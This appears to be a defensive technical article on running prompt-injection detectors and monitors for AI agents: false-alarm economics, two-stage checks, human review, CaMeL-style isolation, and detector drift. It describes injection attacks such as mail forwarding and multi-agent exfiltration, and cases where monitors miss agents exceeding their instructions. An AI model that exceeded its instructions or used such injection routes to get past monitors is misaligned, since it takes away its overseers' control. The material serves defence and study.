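Human review is much more expensive than an automatic block. At five minutes each, the 1,000 daily false alarms at the 0.1% rate would take 83 hours to review, more than ten people's working days. At $60 an hour, that would cost $5,000 a day, which is still less than the $9,000 of losses that the alarms could prevent. But to prevent all of those losses, the reviewers would have to recognise every attack, and the agent would have to wait for them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the reviews would take 833 hours and cost $50,000 a day.

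### Second checks

A second detector can check just the items that the first one flags, as in Google's scan of the public web. In the example service, it would read about 1,000 outputs a day instead of a million, so a slow, expensive detector would be practical. If it upholds 95% of the 18 true alarms and 1% of the 1,000 false ones, about 17 true and 10 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 1.8% to 63%. Reviewing these alarms by hand would take a little over two hours a day.

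The 1% is too low if both detectors wrongly flag the same text. The harmless outputs that the first detector flags are the ones that look most like attacks, so the second may flag them too. If it also flags 20% of these false alarms, 200 remain and precision is about 8%. An operator has to test the second detector on the first one's false alarms, because its error rate on ordinary harmless text would be misleading.

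If the service blocks automatically, the second check adds little when the first detector's false-alarm rate is 0.1%. It saves $990 a day in false blocks but lets through nearly one more real attack, which costs $450. It helps much more at a rate of 1%, where it would cut false blocks from 10,000 a day to 100 and turn a loss of $1,000 a day into a gain of $8,450, before its running cost. With a good second check, the first detector can be set to catch more attacks, even if it also raises more false alarms.

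Claude Code's action monitor works this way. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags a call, the same model re-examines the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic reports that the first stage flagged 8.5% of its employees' real tool calls and that 0.4% of all calls remained blocked after the second, so the second stage upheld about one false alarm in 20. It also upheld 96% of the true alarms in a synthetic test of data theft.

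The monitor did worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions without any injection, where the share of missed actions rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

#### Resumes

*RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026) tests a two-stage detector on resumes from the job site Indeed. The first stage is a small model trained on synthetic injections placed in real resumes, with its threshold set to catch 99% of attacks in a synthetic test. The second stage is GPT-5-mini. The paper tests both on 168 real resumes with injections and 1,777 harmless ones.

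The first stage flagged 3.52% of the harmless resumes, or about 63. The full system wrongly flagged three harmless resumes and caught 165 of the 168 attacks, so its precision and detection rate were both 98.2%. GPT-5-mini alone caught one more attack but raised seven false alarms. The two-stage system cut the estimated cost from $389 to about $14 per million resumes because GPT-5-mini processed few of them.

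Precision would be much lower in Indeed's normal traffic because the researchers deliberately included many attacks in the test. They put the real rate at no less than about 0.01%. At that rate, three false alarms per 1,777 harmless resumes imply a precision of about 5%, though anything from 2% to 22% is plausible because the estimate rests on only three errors. At the 0.07% rate of explicit instructions in hireEZ's resumes, precision would be about 29%. The second stage still improves precision greatly, since the first stage alone would have a precision of about 0.3% at the 0.01% rate.

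The way the researchers found the resumes may also inflate the measured detection rate. A language model picked out suspicious uploads and people then reviewed a selection of them, so the test set probably contains few attacks that language models tend to overlook. Both stages had trouble with very short injections, some of which could pass for a sincere plea for the job. Augey and colleagues recommend using part of the savings to run the second stage on a random sample of the resumes the first stage passes. Without such a sample, an operator gets no information about what the first stage misses.

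#### Agent skills

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces in two stages. First, a small language model processes each skill, and the software keeps the five passages that draw the most attention from the model, on the theory that an injection has to attract attention to work. A larger model then judges those passages. The scan cost about $34, compared with an estimated $76 to have the larger model read every skill in full.

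Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills, some of which only the full reading had flagged.

| Verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive or dual-use tools, such as software for security testing | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The published precision of 83% is 131 out of 158, which leaves out the dual-use tools and the disputed skills. Including them, precision would be between 36% if none were malicious and 92% if all were. Someone removing bad skills would have to decide all 359 cases, so the disputed third would probably take much of their time.

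The scan also gives some evidence on whether to act only when two detectors agree. Acting only on skills that both the two-stage scan and the full reading flagged would have reduced the false alarms from 27 to three, but it would have caught only 59 of the 131 malicious skills. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the two-stage scan caught 11 at the strict threshold used for the marketplaces, so many other malicious skills may have escaped both methods.

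### Grouping alarms and waiting for more

Security teams have long grouped alerts to reduce their work. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied analysts in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks for intrusions. These analysts call the output of a single tool an alert. A central system combines related alerts into an alarm, which an analyst investigates.

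Grouping similar alarms by source doesn't make the detector more accurate, but it lets an analyst handle many alarms with one decision. Suppose the example service's 1,000 false alarms come from 40 sources, such as newsletters and report templates, and that each source's outputs are nearly identical. If the 18 true alarms come from 18 other sources, the analyst has 58 groups to review instead of 1,018 alarms. Reviewing them takes under five hours, and 31% of the groups contain true alarms.

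Exempting a whole source from screening after one review would be risky, because an attacker who could get text into a trusted newsletter would then face no detector. Exempting only the reviewed text, or a template whose variable parts are still screened, is safer.

The choice of grouping also affects which attacks stand out. In the skills scan, Etteib and colleagues found five clusters, totaling 19 skills. The skills in each cluster appeared to come from unrelated authors, but their code or instructions led to the same attacker's servers. Grouping skills by the web address they contact brought together these campaigns, which grouping by author would have split up.

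Repeated alarms from one source can justify a response that a single alarm doesn't. Suppose one sender in 50,000 is an attacker who sends only injections, and the detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds that the sender is an attacker by 90. The probability that the sender is an attacker is 0.18% after one alarm, 14% after alarms on two messages in a row, and 94% after three. Alarms on near-copies of the same message are not independent, so the second and third add almost no evidence.

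*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models this kind of decision for computer networks, where hackers are a tiny share of users. It derives how long an operator should wait after a signal before acting. The optimal policy is often hard to implement, so the paper also proposes a simpler, short-sighted version. In simulations, this version did better than common practices such as acting after a fixed number of signals. Claude Code's limits of three consecutive blocks and 20 in total are rules of that kind.

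Waiting makes sense if an attacker needs time or several tries to do harm, as when an account is probing a detector or an intruder is still exploring a network. It makes much less sense for an agent that can forward a mailbox within seconds of reading one email. In that case, the operator can block the flagged text at once and wait only before punishing the sender.

### How people handle alarms

An alarm can ask the user to approve the action, but users approve nearly everything. Anthropic reports that they accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. To find out whether users would notice a dangerous request, it had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, without running it. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic monitor blocked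 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Suppose each question takes ten cents' worth of the user's time and users catch 13.6% of attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, asking would cost the example service about $1,000 a day and prevent about $1,220 of losses. Unlike blocking, it would save slightly more than it cost. If users caught only 5% of attacks, asking would prevent just $450 of losses, less than its cost. Asking more often could therefore make each question less valuable if it led users to catch fewer attacks.

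The testers had no real data at risk, and the dangerous request looked like the routine ones. Users might pay more attention to a question that appears rarely and explains why the text is suspicious. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they read some requests carefully, though plans may just contain more to object to.

Security analysts also face many false alarms, even though they are specialists. Of the 20 security staff who answered Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. In interviews with 21 staff at seven centres, one lead analyst said 99% of alarms were false and added, "we still have to look at them". One survey respondent found one real threat in 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200.

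Many of these alarms were technically correct. The analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from "benign triggers", where the activity matched the rule but had a legitimate reason. One customer sold a folding piece of furniture whose name is also a database command, and every sale set off a SQL injection alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it also catches real attacks. Prompt-injection detectors face the same problem with security articles that quote an attack. The detector's score doesn't show where the text came from or why it is there, so a reviewer has to find out.

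Even a detector that works can fail to prevent harm if staff distrust its alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. According to the study, most centres avoid automatic responses because acting on a false alarm could disrupt the business.

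By contrast, analysts who monitor networks for outside customers said they pass on many doubtful alarms for fear of missing something. These interviews help explain how alarms affect people's work, but they can't show how common each problem is, because the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider false alarms a significant problem.

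*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured how false alarms affect the people who judge them. Fifty-one participants at a university, many of them students, judged 50 simulated alarms about users who logged in from one place and then another too soon to have travelled between them. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. The second group took about 40% longer, and its median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 33%, compared with 80% for the first. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

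Most of the fall in precision again comes from the base rate. The medians imply that the first group escalated roughly a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had done the same, its precision would still have dropped to about 40%, because only seven of its 50 alarms were real. Both groups judged about three-quarters of their alarms correctly. The extra time is clearer evidence that false alarms changed people's behaviour. The experiment lasted under an hour, so it is weak evidence of how someone would respond after months of handling such alarms. Also, 86% of the second group's alarms were false, well below the 98% in the example service at a 0.1% rate.

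Professionals judging their own alarms make mistakes too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their workplace. They were right in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. If reviewers in the example service were also wrong about 17% of both true and false alarms, they would uphold 15 real attacks and 170 false alarms a day, for a precision of 8%. An operator should measure reviewers' error rates by mixing cases with known answers into the queue.

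### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

An operator can also reduce M, the loss from an attack that gets through. David C recommends using ordinary software to enforce fixed limits on what the system can do over trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He cites a simple rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools a stranger shouldn't use.

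Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a less strict rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. For example, an email assistant that reads strangers' messages and has access to the inbox could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta acknowledges that users may approve actions without checking them, and Anthropic's experiment suggests they usually do.

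#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates the agent's plan from the data it reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts or summarises what the program needs. Ordinary software then runs the program. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step.

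*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the software also labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy and allows or denies the call. In the calendar example, the program would fetch Thursday's events and summarise them. A note telling the assistant to forward the user's mail would fail because the program contains no such step. A note asking for the word "pineapple" could still work because the second model writes the summary. If the user had asked the agent to pay an invoice, injected text could still supply the wrong account number, unless a policy prohibited payments to accounts from untrusted sources.

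The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent sent the notification agent a message containing the summary, with that instruction in it. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data out. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate channels.

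#### The cost in usefulness

*From Models to Services* (2026) notes that designs with a fixed plan cannot handle tasks whose steps depend on untrusted data. "Do whatever this email asks" is an obvious example, but debugging software from an error message or returning a purchase by following a web page's instructions can also require steps that nobody could list in advance.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on a small set of generated attack cases.

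| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor, a filter using a language model | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier | 7.5% | 40% |

Without a defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL gave the best protection, but the agent completed only 27.5% of tasks with it. The two filters were equally secure, yet the agent completed more than twice as many tasks with one as with the other, so filters can reduce usefulness too, not only designs that limit the agent. The test set seems to have been small enough that one or two attacks could account for the difference in security between CaMeL and the filters. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version reduced usefulness only modestly for the strongest models and that the reduction tended to shrink as models improved, so CaMeL's completion rate may rise.

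CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL and a similar design took ten to a hundred times as long as an unprotected agent. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that CaMeL used about 35 times as many output tokens on 17 tasks and cost $5.40 in total. Another isolation design, Fides, cost $76 on the same tasks.

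#### What is left for detection

Blocking on an alarm is harder to justify when a hijack can do less damage. Suppose limits on the agent cut the cost of a successful hijack in the example service from $10,000 to $100. An injection that gets through then costs $5 on average, and blocking is worthwhile only if at least one alarm in six is real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, blocking would prevent $90 of losses a day at a cost of $1,000, so logging the alarms would be the better choice. David C thinks such records could be useful because attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed.

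An alarm can also tighten the limits on the agent. Suppose a flagged output stops the agent from sending, paying or deleting for the rest of the session, and only one session in 20 needs any of these actions. A false alarm would then cost about five cents on average. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 10,000 false alarms would cost $500 a day, while the restriction would prevent up to $9,000 of losses at the original hijack cost. This fits OpenAI's advice to reserve automatic responses for narrow measures approved in advance. In the same guide, OpenAI warns that an advisory check should never be the sole protection against an action that must not happen automatically, so the most dangerous tools would need fixed limits whether or not the detector raised an alarm.

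Detection remains most important where the agent has to follow the untrusted text, as it does with an installed skill. Etteib and colleagues point out that CaMeL can't isolate such text from the model that makes the plan. Alarms about skills are also more often correct than alarms about web pages.

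## Keeping a detector accurate as attacks and traffic change

The right response to an alarm depends on the detector's error rates and the base rate, all of which can change after an operator measures them. Drift is a change over time in attacks or harmless traffic that makes the measured error rates out of date. Three changes can make alarms less useful, and each needs a different remedy.

### Which change moves which number

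| Change | What it moves | When the operator can see it |
|---|---|---|
| New attack wording | The detection rate, usually downwards | Perhaps never, unless someone tests the detector on recent attacks |
| New harmless traffic | The false-alarm rate, in either direction | Within hours at a large service, from the number of alarms |
| New base rate | Precision and the number of true alarms, but neither error rate | Within days, if someone checks the alarms |

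Suppose the example service's detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, giving 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. If new wording in attacks halves the detection rate, the total falls only from about 1,018 alarms a day to 1,009, so the change is as hard to notice as deliberate evasion.

Someone who checked every alarm would find nine real attacks a day instead of 18. They would also find nine if the detector worked as well as before but attackers sent half as many injections. To tell which has happened, the operator has to test the detector on attacks collected since the change.

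If the number of attacks doubles and their wording stays the same, precision rises from 1.8% to 3.5%, even though the detector is no better than before. A new attack campaign often brings new wording as well, so the base rate and the detection rate may change together.

New harmless traffic is much easier to notice. Suppose the service adds a tool that supplies 2% of its outputs, and the detector flags 5% of that tool's harmless outputs because their format is unfamiliar. The new tool causes 1,000 false alarms a day, and the rest of the traffic causes 980. The overall false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.198%, and precision drops to 0.9%. The operator gets about 83 alarms an hour instead of 42 and could notice the change on the first morning.

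The overall rate understates how often people who use the new tool see false alarms. If errors are independent, a task that reads ten of the tool's outputs has a 40% chance of at least one. Raising the threshold only for the new tool would limit the additional missed attacks to that tool's outputs, whereas raising it for all traffic would also reduce detections on the 98% of outputs that had caused no new trouble. It would be better still to test the detector on the tool's outputs before launch. A sample of 100 harmless outputs would produce about five flags, compared with about one flag in every ten such samples at the old rate.

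### How quickly trained detectors age

Intrusion detection had trouble with changing traffic long before language models. Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued in *Outside the Closed World* that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack. They also warned that network traffic varies more than researchers tend to expect. They gave these as some of the reasons why detectors that did well in the laboratory were seldom used on real networks.

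Malware researchers have directly measured how detectors age. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two published malware classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. One classifier is a linear model that uses features of an app's code, and the other is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that uses patterns of function calls. The table shows their F1 scores under three ways of dividing the apps.

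| Division of the data | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Random, so training and test apps come from all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last division resembles a deployment. With a random division, the training set nearly always contains a relative of each malicious app in the test set, including relatives that appeared later. With the division in the middle row, a classifier can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones, without recognising malware. Injection data can have the same flaw, as with the telltale token "2026" in AgentDrift.

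An unrealistic share of attacks in the data can completely hide a detector's loss of accuracy over time. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, the classifiers scored 0.94 and 0.96 even on the later apps, but a program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

The closest study of how a prompt detector's accuracy changes over time is about jailbreaks. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

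That decline is gentle compared with the malware results, but the researchers partly simulated the attacks' history. They made 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining 76 that people had shared on one website with different harmful requests, and chose each day's jailbreaks according to users' votes. They also assumed that attackers did not try to evade the detector. If attackers did try, the detection rate could fall within a day.

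Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged version. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better. The attacks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to label the next week's attacks correctly.

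The method worked only under some conditions. A detector that started from one week of labelled data and was retrained every two months caught 95.5% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-alarm rate, the same as one that was never retrained. Using only the half of the data that the detector was least certain about also removed the benefit. Even with weekly retraining, the detector caught only 10% of the successful jailbreaks from one automated method that was absent from its data, and 14% from another.

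When attacks are rare, retraining a detector on its own labels creates a problem that this test could not reveal. About 17% of the test prompts were jailbreaks, so at these error rates more than 99% of the detector's "attack" labels were correct. In the example service, 98% of the "attack" labels would be wrong, and a detector retrained on them would mainly learn to classify its own false alarms as attacks. People therefore have to check at least the items that enter the training data as attacks.

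Piet and colleagues also tried judging prompts by their effects. If a prompt had drawn a harmful answer, they replaced its harmful request with ten others and checked whether the model answered those too. This caught 51% of the successful attacks from one of the two unfamiliar methods and 79% from the other. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, so they suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for an analyst. For injections, an operator could similarly give suspicious text to an isolated agent and see whether the agent follows its instructions.

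### Whether signatures age differently

A signature doesn't change unless someone edits it, so how well it ages depends on whether attackers keep using the pattern it matches. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied this at a company that monitors hundreds of customers' networks. It tracked 130,000 intrusion-detection rules from four rule sets, some with histories going back to 2008, and matched them with 62 million alerts from 2009 to 2018.

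About 85% of the rules never triggered an alert, while 0.5% produced 80% of all alerts. Rules written by the company led to the most investigations per week when they were new, and the number levelled off within several weeks. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that threats had changed and that customers had fixed the weaknesses being attacked. In either case, a rule may still recognise its original attack just as well, but that attack has become rarer and the rule doesn't protect against its replacement.

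The company rarely deleted old rules because, as one employee explained, an attacker might still use the old version of a tool. Keeping an old rule is sensible if it produces no alerts. But rules that produced many alerts were not necessarily useful, since analysts had investigated alerts from only 89 of the 672 rules that produced the most. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) combines alerts with incident reports to separate rules that help detect incidents from those that mainly produce unhelpful alerts. An operator could sort injection signatures in the same way.

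False alarms drove much of the company's rule maintenance. Its own rules received an average of 1.74 meaningful updates if they had caused at least one false investigation, and 0.88 if all their investigations had been justified. *Alert Alchemy*, which draws on interviews with 17 professionals, also found that the number of alerts and false positives was one factor in how rules were managed. Analysts complain about rules that raise too many false alarms, but they may not notice a missed attack.

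Signatures for injections on the public web seem likely to keep working. Khodayari and colleagues grouped their 15,387 injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of the injections. Of the affected pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

Both figures probably make the wording look more stable than it is. A phrase search tends to miss injections with original wording, and the archive search started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it left out pages that no longer had one. The picture was less stable when the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026 and found that about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone.

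Hidden text in resumes is much harder to catch with phrase signatures, because over 90% of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found contains no instruction. A signature can instead describe how the text is hidden. The first stage of one of their detectors looks for text smaller than 4 points or nearly the same colour as its background. Applicants can get around such a rule by hiding text another way. Their other detector compares the visible page with the text a computer extracts from it, so it doesn't need a list of hiding methods.

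Signatures should therefore last longest where people copy an injection without checking whether it works, as many website owners appear to do. They will become outdated sooner where the attacker can see which attempts fail. A signature that describes a property the attack needs, such as being invisible to a recruiter, should outlast one that describes the attack's wording.

### Many attacks, few techniques

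Zorz (November 2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one. Generating more attacks and training on them, the obvious remedy for new wording, may therefore not help.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against small language models acting as agents. They tested 560 pairs of a user task and an attack goal. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairs and yielded 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and yielded 4,282.

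He and colleagues trained agents to resist the attacks in each collection, using reinforcement learning, which rewards agents for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, or having them imitate correct runs. They tried three unfamiliar attack methods on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo. The table shows how many pairs the most successful method hijacked the agent on.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
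|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four cases, but only one difference is larger than two tasks. For Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of having more attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the larger collection produced a much weaker agent with one training method and a slightly stronger one with the other. Overall, the results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily help, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

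He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept rewording a few techniques, because both tools encourage variety but measure it by differences in the text. To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic techniques. They also had a language model score how well those techniques explained attacks from an unfamiliar method. The scores stopped improving early, even as the collections grew. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the tools differ in other ways and the scores came from a language model.

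The experiment tested agents, and nobody has repeated it with detectors. But a detector trained on thousands of rewordings could have the same weakness, and testing it on more rewordings of the same techniques would not reveal it. Operators should count techniques as well as attacks and keep some techniques out of the training data entirely.

### Updating without making things worse

Google has published its process for updating defences in Workspace, the product family that includes Gmail and Docs. According to Gavish, Google learns of new attacks from its own testers, automated attack tools, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, and add it to a catalogue. Software then generates variants, some for retraining the detectors and some for testing them. For urgent attacks, Google uses text patterns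 as a stopgap. Finally, Google simulates attacks on its products with and without the updated defence.

The duplicate check should reduce the repetition that He and colleagues describe, but the generated variants could bring it back. All variants of one attack have to stay in the same set, like other near-copies. The process focuses on new attack wording and Gavish gives no false-alarm rate, so an operator copying the process would need to add tests on harmless traffic.

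In a 2026 talk for the security conference organiser SecWest, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes a process for retraining a detector on both confirmed misses and wrongly blocked prompts. Real attacks are too rare to provide a steady supply of misses, so automated agents attack the live detector. A new version goes live only if its detection rate holds and its false-alarm rate stays within a set limit.

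#### Run the new version silently

A new version should first score live traffic without blocking anything. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 1,000 outputs a day, and 800 of these are the same. Reviewers can compare the versions' precision by labelling only the 400 outputs that just one version flagged. The new version must receive the text before the old one removes anything, or attacks it never received will be counted as misses. A week of this testing may leave out monthly traffic, such as invoices, and will contain too few attacks to measure the detection rate well.

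#### Keep dated test sets

An operator can save a set of attacks and harmless items each month and test every new version of the detector on all the sets. For each test, the training material must be older than the set. Results on old sets show whether the detector has forgotten earlier attacks, which attackers can easily reuse. Results on the newest set show how it handles recent ones. The attacks and harmless items in a set must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell them apart by date. A set also loses its value if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on it.

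#### Label items that raised no alarm

Reviewers label alarms because they have to handle them anyway. But training only on flagged items leaves out the attacks the detector missed. Suppose a skill registry receives 100 malicious skills, 60 of a familiar type and 40 of a new one, and its detector catches 90% of the familiar type and 10% of the new. Reviewers will find 54 familiar attacks and four new ones among the alarms. The new type makes up 40% of the attacks but only 7% of the labelled ones. The detection rate measured on flagged items alone is 100%, because that sample includes only attacks the detector caught.

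The damage is worse if the operator assumes everything else was harmless. The 36 missed skills of the new type then enter the training data as harmless examples, while only four are labelled as attacks, so retraining would teach the detector to let the new type through.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged items can reveal such misses where attacks are fairly common. If 0.16% of skills are malicious and the detector catches half of them, about one unflagged skill in 1,250 is a missed attack, and a reviewer would have to label about 3,700 unflagged skills for a 95% chance of finding one. In the example service, missed attacks are far too rare for this, so the operator has to rely on fresh test attacks, reports of successful hijacks and a second detector that works differently.

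#### Watch alarms by source

A large change in alarms from one tool or website may not show in the total, so the operator should compare each source with its own past and watch for drops as well as rises. For example, if a tool starts returning its text inside images, a text detector's alarms on that tool may drop to zero even though the agent still reads the text.

This monitoring also raises false alarms. If each of 1,000 sources exceeds its limit by chance one day in 100, the operator gets an average of ten needless warnings a day. Real alarms also come in bursts. Vermeer and colleagues examined 50 of the rules that produced the most alerts, and 28% had been quiet until a single event set off many alerts in a day, sometimes thousands. A burst is a reason to look at the alarms before changing the threshold.

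#### Release only if both error rates hold

The last check should cover both error rates at the threshold the new version will use, with separate results for each major source and attack technique, because an average can stay level while detection of one technique falls sharply. The test must also be large enough to detect a decline. With 300 independent test attacks, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so a fall to 87% could easily be missed.

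Small losses can also accumulate. If the release check allows the detection rate to drop by one percentage point per version, the rate can fall from 90% to 80% over ten releases that all pass. The operator should therefore compare each version's detection rate with a fixed minimum as well as with the previous version's rate.

An operator may have to deploy an urgent text pattern before testing it fully, but can first run it over a day of stored traffic and count the harmless items it matches. The pattern also needs a review date, because otherwise it may stay in place for years if it causes no trouble.
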